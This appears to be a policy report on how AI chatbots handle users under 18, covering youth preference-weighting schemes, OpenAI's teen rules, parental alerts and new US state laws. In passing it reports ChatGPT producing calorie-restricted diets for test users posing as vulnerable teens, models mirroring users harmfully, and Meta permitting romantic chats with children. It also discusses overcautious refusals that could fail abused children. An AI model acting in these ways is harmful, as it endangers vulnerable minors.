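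A company can also influence the result without false votes by choosing which teenagers to invite and what to ask them, then publishing only the answers it likes. "Should ChatGPT be friendly?" and "Should ChatGPT pretend to miss you?" would get very different responses. A company that profits from long conversations could then claim that teenagers had asked for its addictive features.

An independent organisation could recruit the teenagers through schools, publish the questions in advance and release all the results. This wouldn't stop parents or friends from influencing a teenager's opinion, but they influence adults' opinions too.

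#### Collecting minors' views has costs

For *YouthSafe* (2025), a project to detect risky conversations, researchers wanted real chat logs from teenagers. They needed approval from an ethics board, then consent from the parents, then agreement from the teenagers themselves. They ended up interviewing 11 teenagers and four young adults. A company could recruit more people, but it would still be collecting some of their most private conversations.

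These safeguards also affect who takes part. Cha and colleagues point out that requiring parental consent tends to exclude the young people at highest risk. For example, a girl who is hiding a pregnancy from her parents won't ask them to sign a form about it. Cha and colleagues also note that children withhold sensitive information when they aren't sure it will stay confidential.

Some material is also unsuitable for minors to rate. The adults who worked on *CAREBench* were warned that they might read about grooming and sextortion, which is blackmail over sexual images. Nobody should give a 14-year-old hundreds of such conversations to compare, so the objection succeeds here and expert proxies are the better choice. For less disturbing subjects, invented conversations like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment avoid most of the privacy problem.

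### Five ways of giving minors weight

#### By their share of users

Under this scheme, if 20% of users are teenagers, their preferences make up 20% of the total. This treats everyone equally, but a minority can still lose every time, as the teenagers did in the pooling example about a friend who has stopped talking to the user. A developer would also have to decide whether to use teenagers' share of all users or their share of those who ask a particular kind of question, which would probably be much higher for algebra homework.

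Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's influence over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. The scheme fails this standard because it would give someone idly curious about contraception as much weight as a girl who is afraid she is pregnant.

#### By parents' votes

In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested giving parents extra votes to cast on behalf of their children, so that governments in countries with low birth rates would pay more attention to families. Members of Germany's parliament proposed versions of Demeny voting in 2003 and 2008, without success. An equivalent system for a chatbot would count each parent's rating once for the parent and again for the children.

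Letting parents vote on their children's behalf gives families more influence but doesn't guarantee that the extra votes reflect what the children want. In the pooling example, 46% of all raters preferred the answer that nine in ten teenagers wanted. If parents cast the teenagers' votes and had the same tastes as other adults, support for that answer would fall to 35%. The difference is not always so large. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the friendly chatbot would still have won if parents had voted for their children, but by a smaller margin.

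Parents may not want this kind of vote. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), 24 parents read 12 exchanges between a child and a chatbot. They wanted controls they could adapt to their own approach and their child's age. A collective vote would make one family follow the preferences of others. It would also serve children badly if their parents are the problem. One practitioner in Cha and colleagues' study criticised a chatbot that advised a hungry child to talk to a parent, because the parent might be an addict.

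#### By competence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and both are equally likely at first. A person who gives the right answer with probability *p* says that it is A. Her opinion multiplies the odds in favour of A by *p*/(1 − *p*). If several people answer independently, one can multiply these factors together or, equivalently, add their logarithms. Each person's vote should therefore have the weight

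$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the side with the larger total should win. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982.

Suppose a dietitian and several teenagers vote on whether a particular diet is safe for a growing 14-year-old, and each vote is weighted by the voter's accuracy. A dietitian who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and a teenager who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Three such teenagers who agree have a combined weight of about 1.2, so the dietitian outvotes them, but four have about 1.6 and outvote her. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, because their answer is no better than a coin toss.

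The rule makes good use of teenagers' knowledge without treating everyone as equally well informed. But it assumes their mistakes are independent. If all four learned about the diet from the same video, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion.

It also needs a right answer, because *p* is meaningless without one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference data typically have no "true label", since people can legitimately want different things. A teenager who prefers a chatbot that asks what happened to one that lists five suggestions isn't making a mistake.

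If a developer treated the majority's choice as the right answer, the rule would count a teenager's preference for an answer as strong evidence against it. In the pooling example, only 10% of teenagers agreed with the majority, so they would get a weight of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

An adult's greater knowledge is not a reason to give their preferences more weight when the disagreement comes from conflicting interests. For example, a girl and her mother may both understand contraception well and still disagree about whether the mother should know that her daughter is using it. Even if the mother knows more about medicine, that knowledge doesn't settle whether she should be told.

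#### Youth panels that advise

Unlike a rating, a panel can explain why teenagers dislike an answer. A panel also fits Brighouse's view that adults should consult children but keep the final decision. Public bodies already run large consultations of this kind. *The evolving digital landscape and best interests of the child* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2026) describes one in Quebec, where a parliamentary committee on screens and social media heard from almost 1,500 people aged 14 to 17. Australia's privacy regulator consulted 235 children aged 8 to 17 and 102 parents and carers while preparing a children's privacy code, but neither consultation was about how a chatbot should answer.

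The weakness is that adults can ignore a panel's advice. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says the company works closely with teens, but the advisory groups it names are made up of experts, and it doesn't describe anything that teenagers changed. A developer could give a panel more influence by promising to publish each of the panel's recommendations with a reply. This would also meet the UN committee's demand that adults tell children how their views affected the outcome.

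#### Minors choose the style and adults set the limits

*Position* (2026) argues that AI should have a fixed floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for variety in matters such as language and tone. The proposal covers users in general, but a developer could divide decisions about minors in a similar way, with adults setting the safety limits and minors choosing how the chatbot talks within them.

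According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users of ChatGPT's version for teenagers can choose accent colours and a voice, while the company decides how the chatbot handles romance and homework.

But style can affect safety. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers can also make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the adolescents rated their emotional closeness to the friendly chatbot at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the plain one, although the advice was similar. Warmth may therefore not be a matter of style in the way that colours are. A developer could test a setting by measuring whether it changes how much teenagers trust the chatbot, rely on it or learn from it. Even then, adults would decide how large a change was acceptable, so minors would control only the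 settings that adults classed as style.

### The schemes applied to three cases

No developer appears to have tried all five schemes, so the table gives likely results and not measured ones.

| Scheme | Romantic partner, 13 | Contraception in confidence, 16 | Homework answers, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | Probably allowed, if adults who enjoy role-play supply most of the ratings | Probably facts; privacy uncertain | Full answers, if most raters are pupils |
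| Parents' votes | Refused, or limited to mild flirting | Probably facts; privacy at risk | Probably hints |
| Competence | No agreed right answer, so no weights | Clinicians settle the facts but not the privacy | Hints, judging by exam results |
| Youth panel | Adults decide after hearing what boys get from it | Adults decide; the panel probably asks for privacy | Adults decide; the panel explains which hints help |
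| Style and limits | Adults refuse; he picks the voice | Adults decide on facts and privacy; she picks the tone | Adults require hints; he picks how they sound |

The last two schemes work best together in the case of the chatbot girlfriend. The boy is 13, the decision is emotionally charged, and the company may profit from his attachment, so adults have good reason to set the limit. They would still set it better after hearing from teenagers. In the posts that Berkane and colleagues read, one teenager complained that chatbots quickly turned sweet romances sexual. Adults who assume that every teenager is looking for sex might not realise that a ban on sexual content would give that user what they wanted.

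The homework case suits competence weighting, because exams show fairly clearly whether pupils have learnt. Weighting by share of users would probably produce the opposite result, since 56% of students' first messages to the ordinary chatbot in the maths trial simply asked for the answer.

If adults ignore pupils' preferences when designing a learning tool, pupils may stop using it. Hallitschke and colleagues describe an app that Estonia introduced in its schools to support learning. After the programme's first year, its organisers found that students used other AI tools more often. A common complaint was that the app asked too many questions. A panel of 15-year-olds might have warned the organisers about this, and could help work out how many questions pupils will tolerate before they switch to a chatbot that just gives the answer. Pupils' preferences matter here even to someone who cares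 only about exam results, because pupils can't learn from an app they don't use.

Clinicians can check whether an answer about contraception is accurate, and most of the schemes would probably let the girl have it. Her request for privacy is much harder to settle. Parents' votes would give the decision to the people she wants to keep out, while weighting by share of users would let a majority of strangers decide. Competence weights don't apply. A panel could report that teenagers often want confidential health advice, as they told the UN committee, but the developer could still side with the parents. Treating privacy as a safety limit would also leave the choice to adults. None of the five schemes protects her privacy unless the adults in charge decide to, so she would need a rule they can't easily set aside.

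## What AI companies' written rules say about under-18s

OpenAI has published unusually detailed rules for its models to follow with minors. In December 2025, it added the Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to its Model Spec. It revised them in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, the version those users now get. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI have each chosen a different approach.

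### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI (2025) had already allowed for such rules in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. Root rules, the highest level, are the same for everyone. System rules come next and can vary with the product or the user, and OpenAI gives age as an example. Users can't override either kind. Context alone can override guidelines, the lowest level. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly accepts some swearing.

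OpenAI prefers to put instructions at the bottom level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". With minors it went the other way. It treats the Under-18 Principles as hard rules, so a 17-year-old can't get round them by explaining how mature she is. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments behind them:

- put teens' safety ahead of any other goal it clashes with
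- promote real-world support, from people teens know offline and from sources they can trust
- "treat teens like teens", which rules out both talking down to them and handling them as adults
- be open with teens about what to expect from the chatbot

OpenAI's announcement puts safety first but doesn't rank the other three principles, which can conflict. A 16-year-old whose boyfriend has just left her may want to talk about what happened. Suggesting that she ring a friend promotes real-world support, but she may find it condescending by the third time.

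Under OpenAI's rules, the model should take extra care when a conversation with a teen turns to self-harm, drugs, dangerous stunts, body image, disordered eating, romance, sex or graphic material, or when a teen wants help keeping unsafe behaviour secret. *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* (Knutsson, 2025) reports that the limits apply even if the user frames a request as fictional, historical or educational. On a strict reading, a 17-year-old writing a play about a violent marriage couldn't have the model act one of the parts, though she could presumably still ask for comments on her script.

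#### The August 2026 changes

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the revision deals with "appropriate relational interactions for teens". With teens, ChatGPT already had to refuse romantic role-play, and now it also shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or is conscious. Adults have weaker protection under a root rule from October 2025, which discourages language that could isolate any user or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

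Under these rules, ChatGPT shouldn't act as the 13-year-old's girlfriend or tell him that it missed him. The parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed were divided on this question, and OpenAI has taken the stricter side. It has also gone against what many families like. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the friendly chatbot, which promised always to be there, and that promise would probably break the August rules. But Kim and colleagues also found a link between preferring this chatbot and anxiety, which gives OpenAI a reason to overrule the preference.

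OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that the company doesn't currently show ads to teens, even on the free version, which removes one way of profiting from their long conversations. OpenAI also promises in the Model Spec not to train its models to increase revenue, or to increase time on the service that doesn't benefit the user. But it can still gain from teens who form a habit and later pay for a subscription, so it only partly meets Brighouse's condition that adults set aside their own interests.

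#### Homework and diets

The algebra request gets a gentler response than the romance request. When a teen seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder can steer him to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and works through the problem step by step. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* says only that the reminders "may suggest" Study Mode. Common Sense Media pointed out that some of the tools leave a developing learner to choose between getting the answer and working it out. It also asked how easily a frustrated teen could get round the reminder in the same chat or by logging out.

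Study Hours may suit the 15-year-old better. He or a linked parent can choose times when new chats start in Study Mode. If he sets it for Sunday evenings, he is acting on his considered preference to pass the exam, because he expects to be tempted to copy the answers when the time comes. Few of the other settings give a teenager's considered preferences this much influence.

The diet plan falls under body image and disordered eating. According to Knutsson, the examples OpenAI published include a refusal to help with extreme changes in appearance. *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), OpenAI's set of proposals to European lawmakers, would stop AI systems from reinforcing harmful behaviour through "restrictive diet coaching" for anyone under 18. The 14-year-old should therefore get help with eating well and encouragement to talk to someone, but no plan for losing ten kilos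 by summer.

A written rule may not be enough. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) describes a test from the previous year in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them about the danger but then produced detailed plans, including calorie-restricted diets. The test came before the Under-18 Principles, so it doesn't show that they have failed. But critics cited by Knutsson say that earlier versions of the Model Spec banned excessive agreeableness and the models still mirrored users in harmful ways. Some of OpenAI's critics nevertheless praised it for publishing its rules, because outsiders need to see a rule to point out that it has been broken. The company has since begun publishing some test results for under-18s.

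### Whom OpenAI consulted

OpenAI showed the December principles to outside experts before publishing them. It names only one organisation that reviewed an early draft, the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. That review doesn't mean the APA approved the final text. In a statement OpenAI printed, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, says he wants AI developers in general to be more protective of younger users, and trusted adults to thoroughly supervise and discuss young people's use. OpenAI has followed this advice only partly, since it has one set of principles for everyone from 13 to 17 and doesn't let parents read a teen's chats.

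OpenAI also draws on a network of physicians and on its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, set up in October 2025. It doesn't name any minors who helped to write either version of the principles, though teenagers may have taken part without OpenAI mentioning it, or sent comments through the public feedback form. In its European proposals, the company promises to seek continuing feedback from teens, parents, educators and experts, but it doesn't explain how it will use it.

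The August rules on relationships appear to have started with adults imagining how a teenager would react. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said staff had identified "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. Kim and colleagues asked adolescents how close they felt to two chatbots, which is a more direct way to look for such cues. OpenAI could test draft rules the same way, and teenagers might notice cues its staff hadn't thought of.

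Brighouse argues that adults may overrule a child's wishes but must first find out what those wishes are. OpenAI's announcements don't show that it did this for the girl who wants privacy or the boy who wants a girlfriend.

### What parents can control

A parent gets controls over a teen's account only if both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours, when the teen can't use ChatGPT, and choose Study Hours. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* also lists switches for voice, image generation, memory and the use of conversations in training. A setting for sensitive content gives parents some influence over the filtering.

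Parents can't read their teen's conversations, but OpenAI sends them a safety notification in what it calls limited high-risk situations. The notification contains only the information needed to support the teen. These notifications first covered self-harm, and OpenAI added eating disorders in August.

A mother might learn from such an alert that the diet plan was part of something serious, and get her daughter to a doctor in time. But a girl who knows about the alerts may stop asking, as Cha and colleagues' point about confidentiality suggests, or ask from an account her mother can't link to. To know whether the alerts help on balance, OpenAI would need to measure both effects and count the alerts it should have sent but didn't. As eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* notes, the software must first identify the user as under 18 and then determine whether the conversation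 calls for an alert, and it will sometimes get each step wrong.

Common Sense Media argues, mainly from what happened on social media, that parental controls do little for most families, who either find them confusing or never switch them on. It tested ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025 and rated it "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said the aim was to make the new version safe "even if you don't use parental controls". In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) adds that teens can't turn off the built-in protections.

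### Private questions about sex, and abuse at home

Sex and abuse are hard subjects for these rules because a teenager may need help with something she can't tell her parents. The table applies OpenAI's published commitments to five requests. Its entries are inferences from the wording of those commitments, and the model may behave differently.

| Request | Reasons to help | What could get in the way |
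|---|---|---|
| Facts about contraception, 16 | She needs accurate information to stay safe | The limits on explicit content, if the model reads them too broadly |
| Not telling her parents about it, 16 | Treating her like a teen and not a small child | The rule on secrets, if the model counts sex as unsafe behaviour |
| "How do I know if I'm gay?", 15 | The question is ordinary and involves no danger | Advice to involve his parents, who may be hostile |
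| Hiding bruises from a teacher, 14 | None; hiding them prolongs the danger | The rule against concealing harm, which works as it should |
| Hiding a call to a helpline from her stepfather, 14 | Her safety comes first | The same rule, if the model applies it mechanically |

A girl who asks about contraception should get the facts. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI committed to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", and the spec's general principles still apply to teens. Explaining how the pill works is clearly different from sexual role-play or explicit content.

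Her privacy is less secure. ChatGPT doesn't show her parents the conversation, and OpenAI hasn't announced alerts about contraception, but this protection comes mostly from the product's design. OpenAI could add such an alert, as it did for eating disorders, without changing the Model Spec. A rule that ChatGPT won't report lawful health questions to parents would protect her better, and a parent who objected could at least see the company's position.

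In its release notes, OpenAI asks the model to encourage the involvement of "parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals" when a credible risk arises. The 15-year-old who thinks he may be gay has asked a question that involves no such risk, and he has done nothing unsafe, so the rule on secrets shouldn't apply either. If he adds that his father would throw him out, there is a risk, but it comes from his father, and a careless model would tell him to confide in his father. A school counsellor or a youth helpline would be a much better suggestion.

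#### When the parent is the danger

Suppose a 14-year-old writes that her stepfather hits her and asks the chatbot not to tell anyone. The chatbot should refuse to help her hide the injuries and encourage her to tell a teacher, a doctor or a child protection helpline. If she is in immediate danger, it should urge her to contact the emergency services. Putting safety first and promoting real-world support both lead to this answer, as long as the chatbot does not treat the stepfather as a source of that support.

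She may then ask how to keep her stepfather from finding out that she called the helpline. Knutsson describes the rule as one against helping teens hide risky behaviour from caregivers. Calling a helpline isn't risky behaviour in that sense, so a sensible reading allows the model to help. But a girl hiding drugs from her father could send a very similar message, since both girls would want to know how to delete a chat or hide a call. A model that treats every such request as a warning sign would fail the child who most needs secrecy.

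The October 2025 spec tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That makes sense if the alternative is helping to build a weapon, but when a child reports violence, refusing to answer may be the most dangerous option.

The alerts could make things worse, because if the girl writes that she wants to die, ChatGPT may notify the linked parent, who could be the man hitting her. The alert leaves out her conversation, which reduces the danger, but it could still provoke him. She can unlink the account, but he will be notified. In its European proposals, OpenAI wants the law to require that linked parents be notified by default when a teen expresses suicidal intent. It adds the words "consistent with the child's age and rights" only to its proposal about notices of changed settings, although a suicide alert could put an abused child in far more danger than a notice about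 settings.

Letting teens choose a second adult to receive alerts would help. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* mentions that adults can add a "Trusted Contact" for extra support. A 14-year-old could also name an aunt or a school counsellor, and ChatGPT could contact that person if the teen had reported violence by the parent. ChatGPT would have to hide the arrangement from the parent, which some parents would strongly oppose, and the aunt might tell them anyway. Even so, this would be safer than sending every alert to the linked parent.

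### How other companies treat minors

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude and was working on a system to detect those who do, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT*. Particle News' *OpenAI tightens teen rules for ChatGPT and tests age prediction* reported that the company flags chats in which users say they are under 18 and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

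Minors can still reach Claude through products that other companies build on it, so Anthropic's constitution, its counterpart to the Model Spec, covers them too. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should adapt its answers when there are explicit or implicit signs that a user is a minor, but should not assume a user's age from inconclusive evidence. For example, if someone who wants a diet plan mentions her ninth-grade gym class, Claude should take that into account, but poor spelling would not be enough to conclude that a user is a minor.

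Under an adults-only rule, the company doesn't have to decide what a 15-year-old may read, but the 15-year-old has a reason to lie about their age. A girl who mentions her age while describing violence at home may get a more suitable answer and then lose her account. If she learns to leave her age out, Claude will probably answer her as if she were an adult.

Google has gone furthest in admitting young children. In 2025 it began letting under-13s use Gemini through accounts that parents supervise with its Family Link app, where they can also turn the chatbot off. This respects parents' role in guiding their children, as protected by Article 5 of the UN convention. Parents have more control over whether a child uses Gemini than over how it answers, which Google mostly decides.

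*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta's internal "Content Risk Standards" had permitted romantic interactions with children. After a scandal, the company removed those passages in 2025 and announced "temporary" measures. It said it would train its models not to flirt sexually with minors or describe self-harm to them, and would block minors from using characters that other people had designed for sexual role-play. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teens' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls, though its general assistant stayed available. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered further changes, including protections involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

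The Meta case also shows why publication matters. Few parents would have accepted the old standards if they had been able to read them.

Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It phased in the change by first limiting these conversations to two hours a day and then lowering the limit. Teens could still use the characters in more structured formats, such as guided stories. This approach is stricter than OpenAI's in one way, since it removes harmless conversations along with romantic ones. It is also easier to carry out, because a company can switch off a feature more reliably than it can train a model to be friendly without ever seeming to care.

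### What changes on the 18th birthday

When ChatGPT identifies a user as 18, it turns the teen protections off by default. It warns the user about a week beforehand, along with any linked parent, and sends a reminder on or shortly before the day. The link to the parent then ends, and with it the parent's alerts and control over settings. Other settings stay as they were. (OpenAI is still introducing the automatic change, so some users have to verify their age to get it.)

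If a 17-year-old is recovering from an eating disorder, ChatGPT should refuse to give her a restrictive diet and may alert her mother. Once she turns 18, the adult rules apply and her mother no longer gets alerts. She can turn on a setting called "Reduce sensitive content", but it restores only some of the protections. She can also link her account to her mother's again.

This respects her new legal status, but OpenAI could use the week's notice to ask her which protections to keep, instead of changing the default for her. Her answer would also help the company evaluate its teen rules. Dworkin justified paternalism by what the child will later come to welcome, and few people are better placed to judge ChatGPT's rules for teenagers than users who have just outgrown them. If most 18-year-olds kept the limits on diet advice but dropped the homework reminders, OpenAI would learn which restrictions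 they had come to accept. The current default makes this harder to measure, because someone who leaves the protections off may not have bothered to change anything.

ChatGPT can also act on the wrong age. If it wrongly moves a 16-year-old to the adult version, only the teen can verify her age. Her parents may get the notice, but OpenAI tells them to talk to her about it. If she prefers the adult version, she has a reason to delay verifying.

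### One set of rules from 13 to 17

The same published principles apply to all users aged 13 to 17. Law and psychology both suggest a more gradual change. Icenogle and colleagues proposed 16 as a possible age for decisions made calmly, and English law lets 16-year-olds consent to medical treatment. OpenAI argues in its European proposals that safety policies should reflect the "developmental needs and capabilities of different age groups", but the minimum rules it lists are the same for everyone under 18.

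There are good arguments for a single age band. Teens and parents can understand it easily, and a company that has to guess ages may struggle to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Some limits, such as the one on sexual role-play, should stay in place until 18 anyway. Under a single set of principles, the model can still explain contraception more simply to a 13-year-old than to a 17-year-old while treating both "like teens".

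That freedom doesn't let the model change who controls the account. A linked parent can decide whether a 17-year-old's conversations are used for training, just as for a 13-year-old, and the 17-year-old can regain that choice only by ending the link. By 16, most users could probably make this choice for themselves, along with choices about memory and study settings. OpenAI could give users these choices at 16 and keep the limits on romance and the self-harm alerts until 18, with an exception to the alerts for teens who report abuse. It could start without more precise age estimates by giving the extra control to users who had proved they were 16 and keeping those whose age it had only estimated on the stricter settings.

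## Chatbot laws for minors and the line they draw at 18

OpenAI could give 16-year-olds more control over their accounts only where the law allows it, and American states are quickly writing chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, who considers the laws in California and New York the most comprehensive so far.

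### California's two laws

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, passed in October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", even if they aren't marketed as companions. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a chatbot only has to be capable of meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship across conversations. The law therefore probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

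SB 243 requires every company that offers a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. A company that never asks about age may not know that a user is 13, so it can avoid these extra duties.

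SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, removes that advantage. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. Under a separate California law, devices and app stores will tell an app whether its user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. If someone uses a web browser and no such signal is available, the operator must meet the standard in the state's social media law. The draft regulations for that law accept face estimates, identity documents and some cryptographic methods, but not a user's own statement of their age.

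Giving everyone the protections for minors would burden adults. Under the text of Adam's Law published by CalMatters (2026), the default settings for minors turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, block push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. An operator that applies these settings to everyone can't change them for a user until it actually knows that the user is an adult, so adults who want more than two hours a day would still have to show their age.

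An operator can also exclude minors, as Anthropic does. It then only has to check users' ages and publish how it does so. This may be the cheapest way to comply for a company with few teenage users, but it leaves the 16-year-old with one fewer place to ask about contraception.

Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the text appears to delete SB 243's rules for known minors on 1 January 2027, which would leave a six-month gap.

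#### What the chatbot must not do

From July, operators that admit minors must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing any of 14 things. They include:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child, or claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion;
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- encouraging disordered eating, or trying to diagnose or treat a health problem (unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device);
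- praising the child excessively for the context;
- encouraging the child to get round parental controls or conceal their use of the chatbot.

The 13-year-old should therefore no longer have a chatbot girlfriend, even if his parents don't mind, because parents can change the default settings but not these rules. The 16-year-old can still get facts about contraception, but if the chatbot recommended a particular pill for her, a court might regard that as an attempt at treatment. The law defines disordered eating by "widely adopted" clinical standards but doesn't name any, so the operator has to judge whether a diet plan to lose ten kilos by summer encourages it.

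The law deals with abuse at home more carefully than OpenAI's published rules do. It expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect. When a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the operator can either give the child a direct connection to a crisis line or notify a linked parent, but it may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child. A later provision doesn't repeat that condition. It requires an operator to notify a parent "if practicable" when it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

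#### Who gets a say in California

Parents get most of the control. Only a parent with a linked account can change the default settings. A 17-year-old revising for exams would be cut off after two hours if her chatbot counts as a companion and her parents haven't linked an account.

The law sets the same time limits for a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old, but it treats 16- and 17-year-olds differently from younger children in two ways. An operator can let them return to saved conversations, or give them a chatbot with memory if it has effective safeguards. Parents must be able to block access completely for a child under 16, but the law doesn't require that control for older teens.

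Minors' only formal role is as test users. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interface with representative samples of children and parents to check whether people can find and use the safety features. A teenager might tell the company that the two-hour limit is hard to find in the menu, but nobody has to ask her whether the limit should be two hours.

A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can also sue for damages, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

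### New York's twelve barred features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a covered chatbot far more broadly than California does. It includes almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, except tools restricted to purposes such as customer service or research help, and systems that businesses use internally.

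The act lists twelve "unsafe" features. Some are uncontroversial, such as sexually explicit output and output that promotes or facilitates suicide. Others concern ordinary conversation:

| Behaviour | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Barred if excessive for the context | Barred |
| Personal relationships | No romantic interest or claim to a special relationship | No suggestion of any personal relationship |
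| Opinions | No specific rule | None framed as the chatbot's own, even if the user asks |
| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on; looser from 16 | No use of personal or health information from an earlier session |
| Playing a character | Allowed, within the other rules | Barred if the character is human or alive |
| Time | Two hours a day unless a parent changes it | No limit |

Read literally, the New York rule on characters would stop a history app from letting a 17-year-old question a chatbot playing Napoleon. The ban on flattery is also unqualified. The evidence on flattering chatbots gives New York a reason to regulate them, but the act doesn't define flattery, so an operator can't be sure its chatbot may tell a minor who has solved an equation, "Well done, that's right". Gluck told LaCasse that "it's unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior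 begins".

The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. Suppose the 14-year-old mentions on Monday that she is recovering from an eating disorder, and on Wednesday asks for a diet plan. Using what she said on Monday would help the chatbot answer carefully, but New York bars it from using information about her health from an earlier session. California's definition of memory leaves out information needed for the child's safety, which avoids the problem.

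#### Users whose age is unchecked

An operator may offer the twelve features only to users whose age it has checked and who aren't minors. Everyone else gets the restricted version, including adults who haven't been checked. A user's statement about their own age counts only if they say they are a minor. Until the state issues detailed regulations, the operator must offer at least two ways to check age, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator must normally delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards.

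The drafting is confusing. The act defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, which looks like SB 243's standard, but a separate condition requires the operator to have checked, so ignorance is no defence. The Business Council, a New York business group, called the two provisions contradictory in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its objection to an earlier draft.

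New York's act treats a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old the same. It also gives parents no power to relax a restriction, so a mother who wants her son's chatbot to remember his maths difficulties may not be able to allow it. Neither parents nor minors have a formal part in deciding which features are unsafe. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list, and will run a website where anyone can complain. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

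### Bills in Congress

LaCasse wrote in late October that the states were acting in place of the federal government. Three federal proposals had made the most progress by then.

The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026 (EDUCAUSE, *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, 2026). Its chatbot provisions are mild. The March version required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and advise a break after three hours, and barred them from posing as licensed professionals (Axios, *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, 2026). Key senators thought the package had little chance in its current form (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). The White House also wanted legislation that would override some state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such legislation could replace a strict rule in New York or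 California with a weak federal one.

The GUARD Act is much stricter and would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the bill unanimously on 30 April. The version in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would require companies to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The original bill would have required age checks for nearly all chatbots, but the committee limited them to companions.

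The CHATBOT Act relies on parents, who could use "family accounts" to monitor and restrict their children's conversations, according to the reporter Derek Johnson. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced the bill with others on 5 August, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026) and the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

Under the GUARD Act, the 13-year-old couldn't have a chatbot girlfriend even if his parents approved. The CHATBOT Act would leave more to his parents, but the same controls might let the 16-year-old's parents monitor her questions about contraception. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) makes a different objection in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, arguing that the act would impose one style of parenting on families that have their own.

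### The EU, Britain, Australia and China

Outside the United States, most of the rules that reach chatbots come from broader laws on AI or online safety.

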